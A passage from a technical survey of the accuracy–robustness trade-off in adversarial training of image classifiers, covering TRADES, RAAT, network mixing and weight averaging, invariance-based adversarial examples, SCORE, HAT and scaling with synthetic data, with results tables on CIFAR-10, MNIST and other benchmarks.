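The true label appears only in the first term, so the attack in step 2 doesn't use it. This is why TRADES works well with unlabelled images, as in robust self-training. It also means that the second term penalises a change from a wrong answer as much as a change from a right one.

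A high β favours networks that are less confident on ordinary images. Suppose there are two classes, and network A gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on an unaltered image and 0.6 after the attack, while network B gives it 0.7 both times. Implementations of TRADES usually measure the difference between outputs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they match. Network A then has an accuracy term of 0.105 and a consistency term of 0.226, and network B has 0.357 and 0. At β = 1, network A has the lower loss, 0.332 against 0.357. At β = 6, network B has the lower loss, because network A's rises to 1.463 while its own stays at 0.357. Lower confidence can turn into an error on an image for which the two classes already had similar probabilities.

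The search for the worst change is essential for robustness. Zhang and colleagues also tested an earlier method that altered images with random noise instead. It achieved 94.64% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 0.15% robust accuracy.

### What each point of robustness costs

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a small network on MNIST at ten values of the weight to see how it affects the two accuracies. The attacker had the usual limit on CIFAR-10 and could change each MNIST pixel by up to a tenth of the range from black to white.

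| Weight β | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | MNIST, standard | MNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 99.38% | 92.18% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 99.35% | 93.21% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

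On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers standard accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2 points, a gain of about four points for each point lost. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. The last step, from 4 to 5, lowers standard accuracy by 1.2 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.4.

Splitting robust error into standard error and boundary error helps to explain why each further point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of standard accuracy. Between weights of 1 and 5, the boundary error falls from 42.3% to 31.1%, but the standard error rises by 5.3 points, which cancels almost half of that fall. Some of the fall may come from images that were classified correctly but vulnerable to attack and are now misclassified. These images move from boundary error to standard error without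 changing robust accuracy.

On MNIST, over the same range of weights, natural accuracy falls by a quarter of a point and robust accuracy rises by 4.6 points. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the task is easier. All these robust accuracies were measured against PGD, with 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, so they might be lower under AutoAttack.

### The curve is not a limit

A sweep like this describes one method on one network and one dataset. It can't rule out a classifier above the curve, and even modest changes to the setup give a different curve. When Yang and colleagues trained their own TRADES networks on CIFAR-10, increasing the weight from 1 to 3 raised standard accuracy from 84.96% to 85.55% and robust accuracy from 43.66% to 46.63%. In Zhang's sweep, the same change lowered standard accuracy by 3.2 points.

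The trade-off also depends on the size of the network. On MNIST, Yang and colleagues raised the weight from 1 to 6 for a smaller and a larger network. The smaller network's standard accuracy fell from 99.26% to 97.54%, and its robust accuracy fell from 96.60% to 93.68%. The larger network kept its standard accuracy of 99.6%, and its robust accuracy rose from 98.10% to 98.73%.

The form of the objective matters as well as the weight. Yang and colleagues compared TRADES with a simple sum of the ordinary loss and the min-max loss on CIFAR-10. With both weights set to 1, training with the simple sum gave 84.61% standard and 40.89% robust accuracy, while training with TRADES gave 84.96% and 43.66%. Both objectives include an accuracy term, so that term alone doesn't explain TRADES's better results.

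TRADES also seemed at first to have a large advantage over Mądry's original training. With a wide residual network and a weight of 1, Zhang and colleagues measured 88.64% standard accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry's method under the same attack. Raising the weight to 6 increased robust accuracy to 56.61% but lowered standard accuracy to 84.92%. TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, ahead of about 2,000 other submissions.

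Later measurements make the advantage of TRADES look much smaller. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a similar wide network with each method, kept the best version from each run, and tested them with AutoAttack. TRADES with a weight of 6 had 85.35% standard and 51.88% robust accuracy, and Mądry's method had 87.49% and 50.96%. TRADES was therefore 2.1 points lower in standard accuracy and 0.9 points higher in robust accuracy. This fits Rice and colleagues' earlier finding that early stopping was enough for Mądry's method to match its successors. The more lasting contribution of TRADES is probably its adjustable weight.

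### Dropout

Yang and colleagues tried using dropout, an established way to reduce overfitting, to narrow the gap between their robust networks' training and test accuracy. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at every training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training images. They switched off 20% of the units on CIFAR-10 and 50% on SVHN. Each cell in the table gives standard accuracy followed by robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD.

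| Training method | CIFAR-10, no dropout | CIFAR-10, dropout | SVHN, no dropout | SVHN, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.51% / 43.51% | 85.20% / 43.07% | 91.68% / 54.17% | 93.05% / 57.90% |
| TRADES, weight 3 | 85.55% / 46.63% | 86.43% / 49.01% | 91.85% / 54.37% | 94.10% / 62.41% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.46% / 48.58% | 84.69% / 52.32% | 91.83% / 58.12% | 93.46% / 63.24% |

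With dropout, TRADES gained standard and robust accuracy on both datasets, as it had on CIFAR-10 with extra unlabelled images. Dropout raised the standard accuracy of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by 1.7 points but lowered its robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

The improvement seems to come from less overfitting. With dropout, the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images shrank from 47.7 to 35.0 points for TRADES with a weight of 3 on CIFAR-10. Dropout thus addresses the shortage of data as much as the objective. Ordinary training with dropout reached 93.87% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, so dropout only narrowed the TRADES network's shortfall in standard accuracy from 8.3 points to 7.4.

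### Easier training on borderline images

Wang, Ye and colleagues looked for a part of adversarial training that lowers accuracy without improving robustness. They selected the training images that a network classifies correctly but an attacker can make it misclassify with a tenth of the usual ε. For these borderline images, they reduced the adversarial changes made during training to that tenth, or removed them. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly moved, and suitably small changes raised standard accuracy. When they weakened the changes on all the other images instead, robust accuracy fell sharply.

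They attribute this to a mismatch between an image and the network's internal representation of it, and call the remedy "robust alignment", which is unrelated to aligning AI systems. A simpler reason may be that a full-strength attack will probably succeed on a borderline image whatever the developer does, so the developer loses little by not defending it.

RAAT uses the smaller changes on borderline images and adds a consistency term. To compute that term, the developer crops and flips an image to make two versions, attacks both, and blends the results. The network learns to give the blended image an output close to the blend of its outputs on the two unattacked versions. In the paper's tests, each idea alone improved accuracy on both attacked and unattacked images.

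| Method, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Standard | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.92% ± 0.23 | 51.81% ± 0.15 | 46.74% ± 0.37 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 79.67% ± 0.34 | 52.14% ± 0.26 | 47.62% ± 0.17 |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% ± 0.21 | 53.20% ± 0.23 | 47.72% ± 0.22 |
| RAAT | 83.69% ± 0.27 | 54.55% ± 0.14 | 47.94% ± 0.25 |

RAAT's gains over plain adversarial training hold up under AutoAttack, at 0.8 points of standard accuracy and 1.2 points of robust accuracy. Its lead over Cons-AT, an earlier method that trains a network to give matching outputs on two attacked versions of an image, shrinks from 1.35 points under PGD to 0.22 under AutoAttack, which is about the size of the variation between runs. On a wide network, RAAT's robust accuracy was 0.8 points higher than that of plain adversarial training, and its standard accuracy was practically the same (87.54% against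 87.49%). The finding about borderline images is more interesting than these margins because it suggests that developers can drop some of the usual training without losing robustness.

### Mixing the answers of two networks

The methods so far train one network for both goals. Another option is to train a standard network and a robust network separately and combine their answers. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, mix the probabilities that the two networks give each class:

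$$p_{\text{mix}}=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{std}}+\alpha\,p_{\text{rob}} .$$

The mixture can still be right when an attacker pushes the standard network's probability for a wrong class close to 1. With α = 0.8, the standard network adds at most 0.2 to the wrong class, so the mixture is right as long as the robust network gives the right class a probability more than 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, higher than the wrong one. For example, if the robust network gives 0.6 to deer, the right class, and 0.3 to dog, and the standard network gives 1 to dog, the mixture gives deer 0.48 and dog 0.44.

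On an unaltered image, the same threshold helps the developer. Suppose the image shows a deer, and the robust network gives dog 0.45 and deer 0.35, while the standard network gives deer 1. The mixture then gives deer 0.48 and dog 0.36. When the standard network gives the right class a probability of 1, it can correct any mistake in which the robust network's probabilities for the wrong and right classes differ by less than 0.25.

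In general the threshold is (1−α)/α. The robust network can't exceed a threshold of 1, so α must be greater than 0.5. The method works if the robust network is more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on ordinary images. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in many robust networks. When the robust network has low confidence, the standard network determines the output, using fragile patterns that an attacker can exploit, but an attacker could probably have fooled the robust network on most of those images anyway.

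Adaptive smoothing adds a third network, which estimates whether somebody has attacked the input and adjusts α accordingly. On CIFAR-100, the combined system had 85.21% standard accuracy and 38.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. When Bai and colleagues submitted it to RobustBench, it was the second most robust entry, and its standard accuracy was ten points higher than that of any other entry. The third network is also a weakness, because attackers have repeatedly found ways past networks that detect attacks. Bai and colleagues trained theirs on a version of AutoAttack aimed at the whole system, and they claim robustness only against the kinds of attack used in training.

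*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) removes the third network and the extra training. It rounds the standard network's output, giving the top-scoring class probability 1 and the others 0. This barely helps an attacker, who could already make the network give a wrong class a probability near 1, but it gives full weight to the network's correct answers on ordinary images. *MixedNUTS* also transforms the robust network's scores to widen the gap between its high-confidence and low-confidence answers. It sets the transformation's three adjustable numbers together with α to maximise standard accuracy while keeping robust accuracy above a set level.

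On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gained 7.86 points of standard accuracy over the best single robust network and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy. Rounding removes the gradient, as some of the defences broken in 2018 did, so Bai and colleagues tested MixedNUTS with both AutoAttack and attacks designed to get around the rounding.

Users can treat a mixture of two networks as a single classifier, so its results show that the robust network was giving up several points of standard accuracy for less than one point of robustness. Part of the gain, though, comes from the standard network's pretraining, which can use much larger image collections. The mixture also takes more computation to run, because every input has to pass through both networks, and through a third in adaptive smoothing. But a developer can change the balance at any time by adjusting α, whereas changing the weight in TRADES requires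 training a new network.

### Averaging the weights

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, avoid the extra running cost by averaging the weights of the two networks instead of their outputs.

1. Start two networks of the same design. Train one on unaltered images and the other adversarially, each with its own learning rate and other settings.
2. After every update, move a third set of weights slightly towards a weighted average of the two networks.
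3. From the 75th of 120 passes through the data, copy the third set of weights back into both networks at regular intervals, so that they don't drift too far apart for averaging to work.
4. Keep only the third set of weights, which make up a single network of the original size.

| Dataset and network | Adversarial training, standard / AutoAttack | Generalist++, standard / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
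| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.32% / 44.37% | 89.09% / 46.07% |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 87.32% / 46.11% | 91.03% / 52.91% |
| CIFAR-100, wide network | 57.74% / 25.64% | 66.66% / 26.86% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.02% / 34.96% | 65.48% / 35.88% |

The attacker's limit was 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet, where the test used 5,000 images. Both accuracies rose in every row, but by much less on ImageNet. The paper also proves that low error in the separate networks limits the error of the averaged one. The proof assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

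Other methods also use weight averaging. *Tug-of-War No More* (Dong, Qu and colleagues, 2026) merges task vectors in vision-language models, which process images and text together. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original ones. Merging these vectors lets developers try different balances without retraining the model each time.

Some of Generalist++'s gain in robust accuracy probably reflects weak baselines. In the 2026 comparison by Wang, Ye and colleagues, plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reached 46.74% under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18 and 50.96% with a slightly shallower wide network. The corresponding figures in the table are 44.37% and 46.11%. Against the stronger baselines, Generalist++ still has 6.2 and 3.5 points more standard accuracy, but its robust accuracy is 0.7 points lower in one case and 2.0 points higher in the other.

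Averaging an adversarially trained network's weights over the course of training can also improve it, without using a standard network. Wang, Ye and colleagues report 83.50% standard accuracy and 49.89% accuracy under AutoAttack for this method, on a close relative of ResNet-18. Compared with this, Generalist++ gains 5.6 points of standard accuracy and loses 3.8 points of robust accuracy. That is a better rate than in the TRADES sweep, where lowering the weight from 2 to 0.2 gained 4.3 points of standard accuracy and lost 10.5 points of robust accuracy.

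## When training demands the same answer for inputs that differ

Adversarial training may also lower accuracy because it requires the same answer for every input in the perturbation set. If a permitted change alters an input's correct answer, a network with perfect robust accuracy, as researchers measure it, has to get the changed input wrong.

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) distinguishes two meanings of robustness. Under the first, a classifier is robust at an input if it classifies every nearby input correctly. Under the second, it is robust if it classifies the original input correctly and gives the same answer for every nearby input. Robust accuracy measures the second, which is equivalent to the first only if all these inputs have the same true label.

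### Keeping the answer after the digit has changed

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for images on which a robust network should change its answer but doesn't. Write O(x) for the label that people give an image x. An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's answer f and leaves O alone. An invariance-based adversarial example x* does the opposite:

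$$f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad O(x^*)\neq O(x),\qquad \lVert x^*-x\rVert\le\varepsilon .$$

Over-refusal, in which a language model turns down a harmless request, may be a similar mistake.

Unless the distance between images reflects how much their meaning differs, no choice of ε can both protect the network from changes that keep the label and leave it sensitive to changes that alter it. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives x a new label. If ε is smaller than ε*, larger changes that keep the label may still fool the network. If ε is larger than ε*, training teaches the network to ignore a change that should alter its answer. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the problem with two altered copies of a goldfinch photograph, one with a pineapple in place of the bird and the other with imperceptible random noise. Both are the same Euclidean distance from the original. A better measure of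 distance would fix this, but they proved that finding one is as hard as the original task, because a classifier could then always be right by copying the label of the nearest example.

They tested the idea on MNIST, the only image dataset on which networks had become strongly robust. Pixel values ranged from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

1. Take a test digit, and rotate and shift training digits of other classes slightly, which doesn't change what they are.
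2. Pick the altered training digit that is closest to the test digit.
3. Change the test digit towards it, within the attacker's limit. If the limit is on the number of pixels, split the difference into clusters of pixels and apply only some of them.
4. Show the result to people. Count it as a success if at least 70% of them agree on a new label.

These steps don't involve any network, so the same images can be used to test every network. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. The last three columns of the table show how often each network's answers matched the human labels on the successful images. The adversarially trained network had learned to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Binary-ABS is another defence for MNIST.

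| Permitted change | Images people relabelled | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55 of 100 | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21 of 100 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37 of 100 | 51% | 16% | 8% |

All three networks agreed with people on 99% of the unmodified digits. The undefended network did badly on the altered ones, but the robust networks did much worse. Agreement is lower at 0.3 than at 0.4 because a smaller alteration that still changes people's answer is less likely to change a network's. The middle row covers only 21 images, so its percentages are rough, but the pattern held when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against increasingly large changes. Networks trained against larger changes agreed with people less often.

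They also tested a network whose developers had proved that it gives the original label to at least 87% of test digits after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand within that limit, the network agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but most people who saw these digits no longer thought the original label was right.

MNIST easily passed Yang and colleagues' separation test, since the closest digits of different classes were more than 0.7 apart. Yet a change of 0.3 was enough to give some digits a new label.

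### Features that are too robust

Adversarial training barely reduces standard accuracy on MNIST, so excessive invariance evidently doesn't always cause errors on unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a variant of the weak-feature task. The true class is the sign of a feature with size ½. A second feature has size 1 and almost nothing to do with the class outside the dataset. But the dataset's collectors discarded unusual examples, and in the remaining data the second feature agrees with the class, say, 95% of the time.

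A classifier that uses only the second feature has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy against an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.99. But a shift of just over 0.5 in the first feature changes the true class, and the classifier ignores that feature. The test set has no examples that would reveal this mistake. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may play the same role, since it predicts the digit 8 fairly well and still does so after changes of 0.4.

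If a developer knows which features shouldn't matter, varying them in training should help. Networks that also trained on rotated and shifted digits agreed with people more often, but those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended network.

Tramèr and colleagues had only scattered evidence for photographs, mostly from large changes. Earlier researchers had fooled people on CIFAR-10 with changes of 25 per colour value, about three times the usual limit of 8. In 2020, researchers could still think the usual limit was safe.

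### Attacked photographs that people misread

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the usual limit directly in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best CIFAR-10 network had 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can process images, classified these attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified the originals.

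The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network. These images often show a clear object of the wrong class, such as a bird where the original showed a cat. The other invalid images are too muddled to show anything clearly.

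Assuming people would have classified the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set was 90.46%, close to the level at which the same paper's scaling laws predict that robust accuracy will stop rising. Without the invalid images, the network classified 7,371 of 9,273 correctly, or 79.49%, and the human average is 96.46%.

These figures are best treated as rough, because there were only three raters, all from the team. The attack was designed to fool the network, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack designed for them. Some of the images were also hard before the attack. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the unaltered ones, which implies that they got roughly 11 to 15% of the unaltered ones wrong. Three or four of the 9.5 points of human error would therefore have occurred without any attack.

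The revised score of 79.49% may also be too high. The raters saw only images that had fooled the network, so they couldn't find the opposite failure, in which the picture changes and the network wrongly keeps its answer. The leaderboard counts those cases as successes.

Invalid images can affect standard accuracy only if they appear in training, and there is little evidence that they do. Bartoldson and colleagues show one image of a horse that looks like either a horse or a dog after the ten-step PGD attack used in training. They call these results preliminary and don't estimate how common such images are.

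### A robust error that the truth can minimise

Even when the right label stays the same, it may become less certain. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that adversarial training handles this badly. Write p(y|x) for the true probability of each label given an image, and p_θ for the network's estimate. Mądry's robust error is, in expectation,

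$$\mathcal R_{\text{Mądry}}=\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big],$$

where B(x) contains every permitted version of x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The network's output at x′ has to match the true probabilities at x. Pang and colleagues instead compare it with the true probabilities at x′, and call the result the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE:

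$$\mathcal R_{\text{SCORE}}=\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big].$$

Suppose there are only two images, equally common, and an attacker can turn either into the other. One is a deer with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6. The table compares a network that outputs these true probabilities with one that outputs 0.75 for both.

| Network's probability of deer | Mądry's robust error | SCORE |
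|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (the truth) | 0.269 | 0 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.072 |

Under Mądry's definition, the exactly correct network appears four times worse than the one that gives both images the same output. Neither network loses accuracy, since both label each image "deer". But if the second image were a deer with probability 0.4, a network that output 0.65 for both images would assign that image the less likely class.

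Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so developers can't compute SCORE. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing the divergence with a distance D that obeys the triangle inequality. The distance from the truth at x′ to the network's output at x′ is then at most the distance from the truth at x′ to the truth at x, plus the distance from the truth at x to the network's output at x′. With the same argument in the other direction, this gives

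$$\big|\mathcal R^{D}_{\text{Mądry}}-C\big|\;\le\;\mathcal R^{D}_{\text{SCORE}}\;\le\;\mathcal R^{D}_{\text{Mądry}}+C,$$

where C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within each perturbation set. Reducing Mądry's error helps at first, because it lowers the upper limit on SCORE. Once that error falls below C, reducing it further raises the lower limit. In a small simulation where C was about 0.12, SCORE began to rise at about that point while Mądry's error kept falling. Pang and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of robust overfitting, though not a conclusive one.

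Training with plain distances didn't work well, so the practical method uses squared error instead of the divergence. All the results below are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and those in the last two rows also use a million synthetic images.

| Method and network | Standard | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| The same with squared error | 82.80% | 49.63% |
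| TRADES, ResNet-18 | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| The same with squared error | 83.75% | 49.57% |
| Earlier best method, wide network | 85.97% | 60.73% |
| The same with squared error, weight 3 | 88.61% | 61.04% |

The ResNet-18 results with squared error also reflect a cap on the loss. The 2.6-point gain on the wide network depends largely on the low TRADES weight. At a weight of 6, squared error gave only 86.64% standard accuracy, with almost the same robust accuracy. In Zhang's original sweep, lowering the weight reduced robustness much more.

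These gains are useful, but they are weak evidence for the theory behind them. A network trained with squared error still learns the original label throughout the perturbation set. It may do better simply because squared error can't exceed 2. The usual loss grows without limit as the network's probability for the given label approaches zero, so a few images that no longer fit their labels can dominate training. Pang and colleagues also assume that the most likely label never changes within the perturbation set, so their method isn't designed for the invalid images that Bartoldson's raters found.

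### Stopping the margin from growing too wide

Adversarial training can also make a network keep the same answer for larger input changes than the developer specified. Tramèr and colleagues found that MNIST networks trained against changes of 0.2 were worse than an undefended network at detecting meaningful changes of 0.3 or more. *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) found that adversarial training moves the decision boundary of deep networks unnecessarily far from the training images in certain directions, which lowers accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) reached much the same conclusion.

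Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) adds examples that limit how far the boundary can move.

1. Train a standard network in the ordinary way.
2. For each image x, find the worst permitted change δ for the network in training, as in TRADES.
3. Record the class ỹ, often a wrong one, that the standard network gives to x + δ.
4. Go twice as far in the same direction, to x + 2δ, and use ỹ as the label there.

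With β and γ as adjustable weights, the loss is

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,L\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)+\gamma\,L\big(f(x+2\delta),\tilde y\big).$$

Suppose the image shows a deer, δ raises one colour value from 100 to 108, and the standard network labels the image "dog" at 108. The network in training should still label it "deer" at 108 but "dog" at 116, so its boundary has to lie between 108 and 116. The developer still demands the original label within the attacker's limit, so HAT removes only the excess margin beyond that limit.

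*Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists HAT at 84.90% standard and 49.08% AutoAttack accuracy with a ResNet-18, and at 86.12% and 51.75% with a wide network. The ResNet-18's standard accuracy is 3.4 points higher than that of Pang's TRADES baseline, with about the same robust accuracy. The wide network's standard accuracy is only 0.8 points higher than the TRADES result that Wang, Ye and colleagues report, and 1.4 points lower than their result for plain adversarial training. The results being compared come from different research groups, so differences of a point or so may come from other training choices.

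*Helper-based Adversarial Training* (2022), the page for Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's code, lists 88.16% clean accuracy and 60.97% robust accuracy for a wide network trained with additional data. Pang's result with squared error is nearly the same, although the two methods change different parts of the loss.

### How much of the loss this could explain

Many researchers accept that adversarial training is too strict in requiring the same answer for an image and its altered versions. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) says that requiring equal consistency around every image is a widely recognised reason for lost accuracy, and *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* describes fixed labels as noisy for altered images. It is less clear how much this requirement reduces accuracy.

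Bartoldson's network falls 26.3 points short of perfect robust accuracy, and the human study estimated that invalid images account for 7.3 of those points. The other 19 come from images that at least some of the raters could still read. Invalid images probably caused a smaller share of the errors of Mądry's network, which failed on more than half the test images under attack. That share may grow as networks improve, because earlier work on larger photographs found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks.

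The only evidence of how much overly strict targets reduce standard accuracy is how much the remedies recover. At roughly constant robust accuracy, squared error and HAT raise standard accuracy by between almost nothing and 3.4 points, and some of that gain may come from better optimisation or less overfitting. Ordinary networks reach about 95% on CIFAR-10. HAT's ResNet-18 is still ten points lower, and Pang's wide network is more than six points lower even with a million extra images. Overly strict targets therefore seem to be a real but minor cause of the loss at ε = 8/255. They would matter more at larger ε, where more of the permitted changes alter what the picture shows.

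Pang and colleagues expect a trade-off to persist when training data are limited. Their definition guarantees only that the true probabilities are the best possible answer, and a network still has to learn them from examples. When they trained a small network on six examples, it did better with SCORE than with Mądry's error but still didn't recover the true probabilities.

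## How far more data and larger models have closed the gap

Between 2018 and 2024, developers raised both the standard and robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers, mainly by training larger networks on more images. The progress is easy to follow on RobustBench, which tests every network with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

### The record since 2018

The first large improvement came in 2019, when Carmon and colleagues added half a million unlabelled photographs to the training data. Gowal and colleagues also used extra photographs in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), but with a network about seven times larger. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi and colleagues added CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. Wang, Pang and colleagues replaced the extra photographs with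 images from a generative model in 2023, and Bartoldson and colleagues used six times as many generated images in 2024.

The table compares each network's standard accuracy with the accuracy Bunzel records for the best ordinary classifier of its time. For 2018, the table uses 96.0% instead of Bunzel's 93.57%, which is too low because the same paper reports 96.0% for a 2016 network.

| Network | Extra training images | Standard | Robust | Best ordinary classifier | Gap in standard accuracy |
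|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, 2018 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% | 96.0% | 8.9 |
| Carmon, 2019 | photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% | 99.37% | 9.7 |
| Gowal, 2020 | photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% | 99.50% | 8.4 |
| Rebuffi, 2021 | photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% | 99.50% | 7.3 |
| Wang and Pang, 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% | 99.50% | 6.3 |
| Bartoldson, 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% | 5.8 |

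Robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points in six years, while the gap in standard accuracy shrank by only three. Ordinary classifiers were improving too. Mądry's network made about three times as many errors on unaltered images as the best ordinary classifier of its time, and Bartoldson's makes more than twelve times as many. This comparison puts the robust networks at a disadvantage, though, because Bunzel's list includes classifiers pretrained on very large collections of other photographs.

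Bartoldson's network was still first on the leaderboard in April 2026, but it no longer has the best published result. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.76% standard accuracy and 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, though one of its tables gives the second figure as 74.94%. The model is a vision transformer, which splits a picture into patches and learns how to relate them. Its standard accuracy is 3.7 points below the best ordinary classifier's and almost equal to that of the ordinary network from 2016. The leaderboard doesn't list this transformer, so its result lacks the independent check that the others have had.

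### Training on generated images

The synthetic images come mostly from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures like their training images. Researchers usually measure image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the activations that generated and real images produce in a standard network. A lower score is better, and 0 would mean that the two sets match by this measure.

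The quality of synthetic training images matters more than their number. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10, a common wide residual network with 36 million weights, on 100 million synthetic images. It reached 87.50% standard accuracy and 63.38% robust accuracy. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained the same design for slightly longer on 20 million images from a better generator, and reached 92.44% standard accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy.

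Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images while keeping training length constant. They used a smaller vision transformer than in their best result and tested it with 40 steps of PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

| Share of synthetic images | Standard | Robust, 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
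| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

A transformer needs more data than a WideResNet, which probably makes the improvement unusually steep. The network in the last row was adversarially trained without any real photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet only on synthetic images and obtained a similar result, with 93.27% standard and 71.7% robust accuracy.

It is surprising that synthetic images help, because a generator trained on CIFAR-10 has seen the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier and can't supply facts about deer or ships that those photographs lack. For this reason, RobustBench doesn't count synthetic images as extra data. In Prach and Lampert's lookup-table task, a generator would be useless, because the missing entries can't be inferred from the training set. On CIFAR-10, however, the original photographs evidently contain much more of the robust pattern than adversarial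 training alone extracts from them. Part of the problem described earlier as a shortage of data is therefore a lack of good methods for using the data.

With this many images, giving up standard accuracy also stops improving robustness, at least over part of the range. Wu and colleagues trained their smaller transformer with different weights on the TRADES consistency term. In Zhang's original experiment, raising this weight from 2 to 5 had lowered standard accuracy by 3.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points.

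| TRADES weight | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
| AutoAttack | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

Each figure seems to come from a single run, so the small differences in robust accuracy mean little. But raising the weight from 2 to 6 lowered standard accuracy by 2.1 points and clearly didn't improve robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues didn't try weights below 2, where there may still be a trade-off between the two.

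### A scaling law for robustness

Researchers use scaling laws to predict how a language model's loss falls as they add parameters and data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted such a law to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, adding a variable for the quality of the synthetic training images.

1. They generated seven sets of images with FIDs from 35.54 to 1.65, producing the worst sets by stopping a diffusion model after fewer steps.
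2. They trained eight WideResNets, with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million images. The networks saw nearly every image only once.
3. They measured each network's TRADES loss on attacked test images and fitted five constants to the results for the best set of images.
4. Keeping those constants fixed, they fitted two more to the results for three other sets, to capture the effect of quality.
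5. They checked the predictions on two sets they hadn't used for fitting.

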